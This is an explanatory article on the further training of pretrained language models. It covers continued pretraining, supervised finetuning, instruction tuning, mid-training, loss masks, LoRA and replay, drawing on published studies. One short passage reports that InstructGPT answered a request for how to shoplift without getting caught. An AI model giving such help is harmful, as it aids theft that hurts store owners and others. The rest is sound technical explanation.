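# Continued Pretraining, Supervised Finetuning and Instruction Tuning: What Each Adds to a Pretrained Language Model

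## What is a pretrained model, and how can it be trained further?

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how text continues by training on a very large collection of text. Few people use one directly. Developers first train it further on more raw text, example tasks with the desired answers, or human judgements of its output. Chat assistants are made through several such rounds. The names for these rounds overlap and people use them loosely, but training works in much the same way in each.

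Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. The network reads a run of tokens and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, works through the sentence "I really like chocolate": give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If that was 0.5, the negative natural logarithm is 0.69; if it was 0.01, the figure is 4.61. The average of these figures over all n tokens of a text is the next-token loss:

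L = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

A low loss means the model gave high probability to what actually came next. The network's learning is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. After each batch of text, the training software calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the loss, then makes all the changes at once. This step is called a gradient update, and training consists of many thousands of them.

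Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. It needs no human labels, because the text already contains the answers the model is trained to predict. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started from a Google model with 137 billion weights, pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, code, dialogue and Wikipedia.

### What a base model does

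A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. In its report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) writes that the early stages of training provide "broad predictive competence and knowledge", while later stages shape the model's behaviour. A base model can translate, summarise and answer questions if the prompt makes the desired output a likely continuation. One way to do this is few-shot prompting, which puts several worked examples before the real question. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, did much worse on reading comprehension and question answering without such examples. Wei and colleagues suggest that this is because a request without examples is too unlike the documents in the pretraining data.

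Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, printed outputs from GPT-3 next to outputs from InstructGPT, the version that they had trained to follow instructions. One prompt was a single bare question: how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with four more questions, among them how to get out of paying for a car and how to win back an ex-girlfriend. InstructGPT answered the question, at some length. (Following instructions and declining bad ones are evidently separate lessons.)

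In the best-known case, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old (reproduced in Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model guesses at a pattern as if the words came from a random web page. Web pages often list several questions or writing prompts together.

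Ouyang and colleagues picked some of their prompts to show the contrast, and the base model does sometimes answer. When they gave GPT-3 a news article on the death of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg followed by three numbered questions, it answered all three, the first one wrongly. Asked about the "anxiety lump" that people feel under stress, it gave a long reply beginning with the word "ANSWER". The first prompt presumably resembles a school exercise and the second a post on a question-and-answer forum, and answers usually follow both kinds of text. So a user cannot count on a base model to answer, at least on requests like these. An instruct model, which is a base model after instruction tuning and any later training, routinely answers them.

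### The kinds of further training

Continued pretraining is further training of a pretrained model to predict the next token in raw text, usually from a domain, language or period that the original pretraining data covered thinly. All the text counts towards the loss, as it did in the original pretraining. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) trained their model for one pass over 2.68 million biomedical papers, about 7.5 billion tokens.

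Supervised finetuning (SFT) starts from the pretrained weights and trains the model on pairs of inputs and the outputs developers want for them. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but the loss usually covers only the output tokens, so the model isn't trained to produce the input (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). One of the datasets Gururangan and colleagues used for finetuning had 4,169 biomedical examples, each labeled with the relation between a chemical and a protein.

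They also tried something that shows where the line between the two methods runs. They stripped the labels from their task datasets and trained on the bare text, and that was continued pretraining again, on the very sentences that served for finetuning afterwards. The subject matter can be identical. Continued pretraining and SFT differ in the format of the data and in which tokens the training scores. (Their model, RoBERTa, was of an older type that fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one, and its finetuning scored a class label instead of generated text. The division carries over to current models, which write the label out as text.)

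Finetuning on the chemical relations alone is single-task SFT, and it produces a model for labelling chemical relations. Instruction tuning is also SFT, but developers mix many tasks, phrase each as a request, and want a model that can follow kinds of requests that were not in the mixture. Wei and colleagues took 62 existing datasets and wrote ten templates in ordinary language for each. An item pairing "The dog runs." with "Le chien court.", for example, would begin with a request to translate the sentence into French. The same item, with the same loss, would be part of single-task SFT if the dataset contained only translations. To test whether the model could follow new kinds of requests, Wei and colleagues removed every dataset of one task type from training, then measured the model on that type.

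Mid-training and post-training are stages of a model's development, and each can include several methods. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives a working definition of mid-training as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than finetuning, that mixes general pretraining data with specialised material such as code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), developers use it to strengthen mathematics, coding and reasoning and to help the model handle longer text, while keeping its general abilities. Post-training covers everything developers do after pretraining and mid-training to shape the model's behaviour, including SFT.

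Mid-training and continued pretraining work in almost the same way, since both continue training a model to predict tokens over large amounts of text. Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, calls the boundary blurry but reports that people tend to say "continued pretraining" when a team specialises a finished model, often another organisation's, and "mid-training" when the original developers planned the stage as part of the model's first training. Wolfe's example of continued pretraining is Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor built from an existing model, Kimi-K2.5. Cursor gave Kimi-K2.5 a long run of continued pretraining on mostly code, then a short round of SFT on coding tasks, then reinforcement learning.

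Two further methods commonly follow SFT. Preference training uses several answers to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better to shift the model towards answers like the preferred one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a learned reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Where the terms came from

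Pretraining followed by finetuning became standard in 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-1, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained a network on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then finetuned it separately for each task, adding one small output layer. Finetuning in this period produced a separate copy of the model for each task. Three passes over the labelled data were enough for most tasks, and the results beat the previous best on 9 of 12 datasets. Radford and colleagues credit earlier work that took a similar approach to text classification, including a method Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder had published that January. They attribute their own advance to the transformer, a network design that handles longer stretches of text.

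By 2020, pretraining collections had grown so broad that it was unclear whether adapting a model to a particular field still helped. Gururangan and colleagues studied this question using "a second phase of pretraining" on unlabelled text from the field, which they called domain-adaptive pretraining. They also used the broader term, continued pretraining.

Wei and colleagues introduced the term "instruction tuning" in 2021 for finetuning a model on a collection of datasets described through instructions. Their tasks came from academic research, while Ouyang and colleagues, a year later, mostly used prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's interface. Contractors wrote example answers for supervised finetuning, which used about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked the model's outputs to train a reward model, which was used to train the language model further with reinforcement learning. Many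 later pipelines keep this order.

"Mid-training" is the newest of these terms. *OctoThinker* (2025), a paper on preparing models for reinforcement learning, says the term reportedly came from an OpenAI job description of mid-2024. OpenAI had used it slightly earlier, in a post about a custom model for the legal software company Harvey. The passage, quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Blog post of April2024*, mentions "domain-specific mid-training" and the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data, which by Wolfe's distinction sounds more like continued pretraining. Some developers called such a step at the end of pretraining a "cool-down", according to IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power*.

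Usage has still not settled. *Understanding LLMs* (2024) classes instruction tuning as a specific form of SFT, which fits how the two work. But *Salute the Classic* (2024), a paper on machine translation, lists instruction tuning, SFT and continued pretraining as three alternatives. Jurafsky and Martin treat SFT and instruction tuning as synonyms and count continued pretraining as a type of finetuning. In *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (2025), SFT means training that updates all of a model's weights. The choice of how many weights to update is separate from the choice of training data. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, works with both raw text and input-output pairs.

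The boundaries of mid-training are also unclear. Tu and colleagues treat it as a distinct stage, while SFU NatLang Lab's lecture *Post-training* (2026) places it within pretraining. OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Mid-training* describes work "classically associated with both pre-training and post-training". Anyone comparing two results on "SFT" or "mid-training" first has to check the training data and which tokens the loss covered.

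### Teaching or eliciting

Researchers also disagree about whether further training teaches a model new capabilities or draws out ones it already has. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), it suggested that the training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts alone. OpenAI reasoned that the whole procedure, including reinforcement learning, could teach the model only a limited amount because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Instruction tuning alone can be even smaller. Wei and colleagues ran 30,000 updates of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens, which is about one ten-thousandth of the size of the pretraining collection.

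That argument is based on proportions, and a small amount of the right data might still teach a model a lot. Jurafsky and Martin say that an instruction-tuned model learns the tasks in its training data and also gets better at following instructions in general. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, by contrast, knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and later tuning selects a style and format.

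The dispute is about what counts as an ability that a model already has. Elicitation means making a model reliably do what it could already do with a good prompt or within a realistic number of attempts. Capability creation means making a model able to do something it could not practically do before. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story prompts in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. This example leaves open whether the further training taught InstructGPT to write the story, or whether GPT-3 could have written it with a better prompt or a few more attempts.

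## How do the data, the loss and the settings differ?

One formula covers the loss in pretraining, continued pretraining, SFT and instruction tuning. Number the tokens of a training text t₁ to tₙ and give each a mask value mᵢ, which is 1 if the token counts towards the loss and 0 if it does not. Then

L = −(1/M) Σ mᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), with M = Σ mᵢ

M is the number of tokens counted in the loss. When every mᵢ is 1, L is the next-token loss used in pretraining and continued pretraining. When mᵢ is 0 on the prompt and 1 on the answer, L is the usual loss for SFT, including instruction tuning. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) writes the loss this way and averages over all the counted tokens in a batch, so a 1,000-token answer has a hundred times the weight of a 10-token answer.

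### A worked example

Take a prompt of six tokens and an answer of four, and suppose the model gives them the probabilities below. Logarithms to base 2 put the loss in bits: a token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one with 1/4 costs 2 and one with 1/8 costs 3. (One bit is 0.69 in natural logarithms.)

| Tokens | Probabilities | Bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 9 |
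| Answer | 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 7 |

If all ten tokens count, the loss is 16/10 = 1.6 bits per token. If only the four answer tokens count, it is 7/4 = 1.75 bits per token. The two losses differ even though the model and the text are the same, so the loss of a continued pretraining run is not comparable to the loss of an SFT run.

The choice of mask also changes the update. Before the network produces probabilities, it gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score. For every token that counts, training pushes up the raw score of the token that came next and pushes the other scores down. With natural logarithms, the upward push is (1 − p)/M, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token and M is the number of tokens that count. The last answer token, with p = 1/8, gets a push of about 0.09 if all ten tokens count and about 0.22 if only the answer does. Without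 a mask, 59% of the total upward push in this example goes to the prompt, so training mostly teaches the model to write the sort of question that users ask.

The mask ends that practice, but the prompt still shapes the update. The model reads all ten tokens, and the gradient from the answer flows back through its computations on the prompt. Training therefore changes how the model uses a question to produce an answer.

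*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes a way to implement the mask. The software formats the conversation up to the start of the assistant's reply and counts the tokens. It then sets the target for each of those positions to −100, a value that the loss function ignores.

The mask can cover parts of the answers as well as the prompt. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), one version of the Mellum 2 model trained on every assistant turn in conversations with several turns. The other version, which reasons before it answers, trained only on the last turn and its reasoning. For this version, the developers turned each conversation into up to five examples, each with a different assistant turn as the target. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* adds wrong answers to the training data and masks everything in them except a closing tag that labels them as unverified,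 so the model practices spotting wrong answers without being trained to write them.

*Post-Reasoning* (2026) tested a more unusual mask on training outputs that contained an answer and a justification. Across three models and three benchmarks, computing the loss only on the justification gave scores 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than computing it on both. The models did not need any loss on the answers to get this benefit, though the justifications presumably carry much of the same information.

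### From text to training sequences

Networks train on sequences of a fixed length, but documents and conversations vary in length. For raw text, packing solves this. The software tokenizes each document, adds an end-of-text token, joins the documents end to end and cuts the stream into equal pieces. A piece may begin in the middle of one document and end in the middle of another.

Conversations first go through a chat template, a fixed format that marks whose turn it is. *Packing Analysis* (2024) describes the Llama 3 template, which puts special tokens naming the role before each turn and an end-of-turn token after it. Special tokens are separate vocabulary entries that ordinary text does not produce. A request to translate "The dog runs." into French would become a marker for the user, the request, an end-of-turn token, a marker for the assistant, "Le chien court." and a second end-of-turn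 token. The mask is 1 on the French sentence and on the end-of-turn token after it, so the model also learns to stop.

Introducing these markers too early can make a model look much worse than it is. In *Olmo 3*, a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tried chat-formatted data in short mid-training runs. The resulting base model kept producing the special tokens in its answers. It scored 0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while a model trained on the same data without the markers scored 49.43. When the team spelled the template out in ordinary text instead, the score was 46.02. The model trained with the markers could still do arithmetic, but the scoring software could no longer pick out its answers, which caused most of the drop. The team removed the template from its mid-training data and used plain line breaks.

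Conversations can also share a sequence, but in *Safety Mid-Training* each conversation gets its own, and padding fills the remaining positions. Ettinger and colleagues packed their SFT data into sequences of 32,768 tokens, which, together with other changes to the training software, made SFT eight times faster. The Mellum 2 developers packed to 131,072 tokens and dropped any conversation that did not fit whole, since cutting it short would remove the ending.

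Packing can let a token attend to an unrelated document earlier in the same sequence. Olmo 3's developers prevent this with inter-document masking in the stage that extends the model to longer texts. This mask limits which tokens the network can attend to, unlike the loss mask, which determines which predictions count toward the loss.

### The settings, stage by stage

The Olmo 3 report gives settings for every stage, so the stages can be compared. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch is the amount of data used for one update. The figures below are for the models with 7 billion weights. The developers used the base model to make Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. SFT for Instruct started from the version of Think that had already been through SFT. Preference training used DPO (direct preference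 optimization), which needs no reward model.

| Stage | Data | Passes or steps | Peak learning rate | Batch | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 1 pass | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 million tokens | 8,192 |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens | 1 pass | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 million tokens | 8,192 |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | 1 pass | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 million tokens | 65,536 |
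| Think: SFT | 45.4 billion tokens | 2 passes | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 million tokens | 32,768 |
| Think: preference training | 150,000 pairs | 1 pass | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 128 pairs | about 16,000 |
| Think: reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | 1,400 steps | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 prompts, 8 answers each | 32,768 (answer) |
| Instruct: SFT | 3.4 billion tokens | 2 passes | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 million tokens | 32,768 |
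| Instruct: preference training | 260,000 pairs | 1 pass | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 128 pairs | about 16,000 |
| Instruct: reinforcement learning | 171,950 prompts | 450 steps | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 prompts, 8 answers each | 8,192 (answer) |

SFT still uses much less data than pretraining, but far more than it used to. SFT for Think is listed at 45.4 billion tokens, which is around 1% of the pretraining total and more than 180 times what Wei and colleagues used in 2021. OpenAI argued that InstructGPT's training was too small to teach the model much, but that argument is weaker for SFT at this scale.

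The learning rate drops sharply after the base model is trained. The SFT rate for Think peaks at a sixth of the pretraining rate, and the preference training rate at less than a three-thousandth. SFT can make a model forget earlier abilities, and small steps limit how much a short run on narrow data can overwrite. Updates can safely be larger when the batch is larger, because averaging over more data makes them less noisy. Ettinger and colleagues track the square of the learning rate divided by the batch size in tokens, which is almost the same for pretraining and mid-training. By the same calculation, it is about a ninth as large for the Think SFT.

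The descent is not perfectly smooth. Mid-training starts at a higher rate than the one pretraining ended on, which practitioners call re-warming. Reinforcement learning for Think also uses a higher rate than the preference training before it. (In the smaller, older OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights, according to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), the rate fell at each step from mid-training to SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning.)

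Developers find these values largely by trial. For the SFT of the larger Think model, with 32 billion weights, the Olmo team ran four candidate learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, using 256 processors for each. To make the final SFT model, the team averaged the weights of models trained at two rates, one double the other. Post-training took about 9 calendar days, compared with 47 for the base model, which is a much larger share of the time than of the training tokens. Repeated runs like these help explain the difference.

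SFT datasets are also small enough to train on more than once, and the smallest usually get the most passes. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) made one pass over a dataset of 150,000 examples, two over one of 52,000 and five over one of about 1,000.

### Should the prompt count?

Masking the prompt is a convention, and researchers have tested alternatives. Some commercial finetuning services let customers give prompt tokens a fractional weight, between 0 (masked) and 1. OpenAI removed this setting from its service, but Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that it had been useful for training data with short answers. Weights from 0.01 to 0.5 gave the best results on multiple-choice tests and short answers, while weights near 1 were better for long answers.

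Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, gave the prompt full weight in the loss and left out only the template markers. They finetuned Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta, on seven datasets, with and without loss on the prompt. Including the prompt raised the average score on 18 standard tasks for every dataset, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. But the untuned base model scored 49.32, higher than all seven models trained with loss on the answer alone and six of the seven trained with loss on the prompt as well. So on these tasks, including the prompt mostly reduced the drop in scores caused by finetuning.

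Results on open-ended requests were more mixed. Shi and colleagues used AlpacaEval 1.0, in which a language model compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. On one dataset the win rate more than doubled, but only from 4.42% to 9.78%. On LIMA, a collection of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, it barely changed, from 33.06% to 32.94%.

The length of the prompts explains part of the variation. In a dataset of scientific literature that Shi and colleagues used, the prompts were on average 24.7 times as long as the answers, so answer-only loss uses about one token in 26. A model can quickly memorise so few tokens. Including the prompt in the loss gives the model more to fit. Models trained this way had a higher loss on their training data than models trained with answer-only loss, but a lower loss on new instruction data, and their outputs resembled the training examples less.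 Shi and colleagues recommend including the prompt mainly for small datasets and for datasets with long prompts and short answers.

Chatterjee and colleagues then ran a much larger search, giving prompt tokens and answer tokens separate weights in the loss, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They finetuned five models on three datasets with all 35 usable combinations, 525 models in all. Averaged over five benchmarks, the standard choice of 0 for the prompt and 1 for the answer was not the best for any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset, and full weight on both was best for only one. The best combination beat the standard one by 6.55% on average.

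Of the 15 gains behind that average, nine were under 5% and the other six ran from about 10% to 20%. The comparison also uses the same benchmarks to pick the best of 35 runs and to measure its lead over one fixed choice, so chance alone would produce some lead. Some of the combinations differ only in the size of the gradient, since weights of 0.4 and 0.4 give the same balance as 1 and 1. It seems safe to conclude that answer-only loss is not always best, but much less safe to pick a replacement from these figures.

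One of their side results bears on the dispute over whether finetuning teaches a behaviour or elicits it. Models trained only on the prompts, with zero weight on the answers, often followed instructions better than the base model did. They cannot have learned this by copying example answers, because the answers did not count toward the loss. Training to predict prompts was apparently enough to bring out some of the behaviour, at least in those cases.

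Developers have mostly continued to mask prompts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the loss covers all tokens during pretraining and the short stage after it, then only assistant tokens during SFT. Privacy is another reason to mask. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers tried to extract training questions from finetuned models. They recovered fewer near-verbatim questions when prompts had been masked during training, though masking did not prevent the leaks entirely.

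### LoRA and full finetuning

Full finetuning updates every weight in the model. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and trains an addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The rank r is small, often between 8 and 256, and α is a fixed scaling factor. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, but it is the sum of only r matrices, each the product of one column of B and one row of A.

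Olmo 3 7B represents each token internally with 4,096 numbers. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B together have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. At rank 256, they have 2,097,152, or 12.5%.

LoRA saves a lot of memory, because training software stores extra numbers only for the weights that it updates. It saves less computation. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, counts the multiplications for one matrix with N rows and N columns. Full finetuning needs about N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and N² to work out the change to the matrix. LoRA replaces the last step with work on its two small matrices, so at low ranks the total is slightly more than two-thirds of that for full finetuning.

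When Edward Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA in 2021, adapters (the added matrices) of rank 1 to 8 matched or beat full finetuning on GPT-3 with a ten-thousandth of the trainable weights. Biderman and colleagues tested LoRA on harder tasks in code and mathematics in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). According to the summary of their Llama-2-7B results in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), ranks 16 and 64 fell short of full finetuning in both continued pretraining and instruction tuning. Rank 256 matched full finetuning in instruction tuning but not in continued pretraining. Biderman and colleagues also found that capturing 90% of the variation in the changes made by full finetuning would take 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

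LoRA learned less than full finetuning, but it also forgot less. After 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining on code, the rank-256 LoRA model scored 0.617 on tests of earlier abilities, compared with 0.545 for the fully finetuned model. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found less forgetting with LoRA even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, so learning less may not fully explain the difference. At large learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more than full finetuning.

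Thinking Machines tested when LoRA does match full finetuning. It trained Llama and Qwen models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. On small to medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, high-rank LoRA followed almost the same learning curve as full finetuning. Lower ranks kept pace at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on the rank, as if the adapter had run out of capacity.

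A rough calculation shows when that might happen. Earlier work suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and a language model's loss on text is typically about 1 bit per token. Rank-256 adapters on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B have 0.70 billion weights, so they could store about 1.4 billion bits, or about 1.4 billion tokens. The 246 million tokens that Wei and colleagues used for instruction tuning would fit easily, but the 7.5 billion biomedical tokens in Gururangan and colleagues' continued pretraining and Olmo 3's 45.4 billion tokens of SFT would not. As Thinking Machines points out, memorising a dataset takes more capacity than learning its general patterns, so real adapters should be able to learn from larger datasets than this estimate suggests.

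An adapter that can hold over a billion bits has plenty of room for new material, so the calculation also weakens the argument that instruction tuning must add little because a small adapter is enough for it. The argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, where LoRA matched full finetuning even at rank 1. In one of these experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. If the score for each attempt supplied at most one bit, the whole run supplied at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of weights in the adapter.

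LoRA's results depend on more than its rank. Many early users added LoRA only to the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Thinking Machines got better results by adding it to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the weights. Adapters with 0.24 billion weights on the feed-forward layers beat adapters with 0.25 billion on the attention layers, so adapter size doesn't explain the difference. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full finetuning, and very large batches hurt LoRA more than full finetuning, regardless of rank. Comparing the two methods at the same settings can therefore make LoRA look worse than it is.

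Later tests have not settled the matter. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to carry out multi-step procedures, using 6,264 customer-support conversations for Zoom and 2,700 about insurance claims. A second language model scored the results. On insurance, LoRA at rank 128 scored 2.10 for task completion, against 4.47 for full finetuning. Raising the rank from 32 to 128 improved the average score by only 0.24 points on insurance and 0.06 on Zoom support.

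Limited capacity cannot be the reason, since a few thousand conversations contain far less information than such an adapter can store. One possible explanation is poorly tuned settings. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) notes that LoRA is more sensitive than full finetuning to its settings, especially the learning rate. The choice of measure may also matter. For SFT, Thinking Machines compared loss, which averages over every token, but a claims procedure can fail because of one missed step. Two models with nearly the same loss could still differ a good deal in how often they complete the procedure.

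## What does continued pretraining add?

Continued pretraining changes a model's next-token predictions. Predicting specialist text well draws on vocabulary, facts and skills. In a legal brief, a model needs only the profession's stock phrases to give "dismiss" a high probability after "motion to". Predicting which statute the next line cites requires a fact, and predicting how the argument ends is easier if the model can follow it. All these tokens count equally towards the loss, so a falling loss doesn't show whether the model has learned vocabulary, facts or skills. Researchers have to test for each separately, and testing for facts takes controlled experiments.

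### The founding experiment

In 2020, Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the subject of the extra text matters. They used four domains (biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews), with two classification tasks in each. To estimate how unfamiliar each domain was to RoBERTa, they compared its 10,000 most frequent words with those of text similar to RoBERTa's pretraining data. News and reviews shared far more of these words than the two kinds of research paper did. They then trained a separate copy of RoBERTa on each domain for 12,500 steps and finetuned it on that domain's tasks.

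After continued pretraining, RoBERTa's loss on unseen biomedical papers fell from 1.32 to 0.99, so the typical probability of the right word rose from about 27% to 37%. Its loss on news, which was already in its pretraining data, rose slightly from 1.08 to 1.16.

As a control, they tested a copy of the model adapted to the wrong domain on each task, such as a reviews model on the biomedical tasks. For what they called task-adaptive pretraining, they made 100 passes over the unlabelled task text, masking different words each time. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over five runs.

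| Task | No extra text | Domain text | Wrong domain | Task text | Domain, then task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Sentence roles in medical abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Purpose of a citation | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| Relations in computer science papers | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| Partisan news | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
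| News topics | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Helpfulness of reviews | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

Continued pretraining on domain text improved scores on seven of the eight tasks and made no difference on the eighth. The average gain was 2.8 points, but more than half of that came from the citation task, which had only 139 test examples. Without that task, the average gain was 1.4 points. Training on text from the wrong domain lowered scores on five tasks, so extra training alone does not explain the gains.

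Continued pretraining on task text worked better than on domain text for five tasks, even though there was far less task text. Most of these tasks involve identifying the role, topic or tone of a short passage, which requires few facts. The gains therefore probably came from vocabulary and style, which a model can learn from a small sample of relevant text.

### Code and mathematics

Larger runs produced gains that vocabulary can hardly explain. *Code Llama* (2023) describes a family of coding models that Meta built from its general model, Llama 2. The 7-billion-weight version specialised in Python outscored the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. Predicting code draws on programming skill, since the next token often depends on what a variable holds or a function returns. Because the smaller model beat one ten times its size, it probably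 gained some of that skill, not only a habit of writing in the right format.

*Llemma* (2023) added another stage of pretraining to Code Llama, this time on mathematics. Its dataset held 55 billion tokens of scientific papers, mathematical web pages and mathematical code. The 7-billion-weight model trained on 200 billion tokens, of which 95% came from this dataset, equivalent to about three and a half passes through it. The other 5% was general text and code, included to limit forgetting. Meta had not disclosed Llama 2's pretraining data, a common difficulty when adapting another organisation's model, so the developers used a public collection, the Pile, as a stand-in.

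### Raising the learning rate again

Pretraining usually ends with the learning rate at about a tenth of its peak. Developers often lower it along a cosine curve:

η = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πs)

Here η is the learning rate, and s runs from 0 at the peak to 1 at the end of training. Someone who continues training the finished model can keep the low final rate or re-warm it and then lower it again.

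Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They pretrained a model with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, which is mostly English. They then continued pretraining it on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection from similar sources, or 200 billion tokens of German web text. During the original pretraining, the learning rate peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and ended at 3 × 10⁻⁵.

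Holding the learning rate at 3 × 10⁻⁵ preserved the old abilities best, but the models learned the new text much better when the rate was raised and then lowered again. A higher second peak increased both learning and forgetting. The length of the warm-up hardly mattered. Without a warm-up, the loss spiked briefly, but after 50 billion tokens the runs were similar.

Re-warming itself causes some forgetting, so Ibrahim and colleagues also tested schedules that hold the learning rate constant at a fairly high level and lower it only when a finished model is needed. The next round of training can then start from a checkpoint saved before that final drop, but only if the team has one. DeepSeek reports doing something similar when it continued training DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion tokens.

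### How much old text to replay

Ibrahim and colleagues then mixed Pile text back into the new training data. They kept the total number of tokens fixed, so every replayed token took the place of a new one. The model's loss on the Pile was 2.17 before the second round of training. The table gives the losses afterwards. The last row is for a model trained from scratch on both datasets.

| Share of old text | Pile, after SlimPajama | SlimPajama | Pile, after German | German |
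|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | not run | not run | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Trained from scratch | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

(The German losses are low probably because the tokenizer, built for the Pile, cuts German words into many small and predictable pieces.)

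Training on German alone raised the loss on the Pile by 1.39. With 1% replay (2 billion tokens of old text), the loss rose by 0.66, and with 25% replay it rose by 0.16. Switching from one English collection to another raised the loss much less than switching to German did, and 5% replay removed most of that increase.

Ibrahim and colleagues settled on 5% replay for the English run and 25% for the German one, and report that the resulting models match ones retrained from scratch when the losses on the old and new data are averaged. The German model had a higher loss than the retrained one on the Pile (2.33 against 2.26) and a lower loss on German (1.16 against 1.25). That trade-off would suit a team that mainly wants the new language, but it might not be acceptable if the team has promised its users no decline in English performance.

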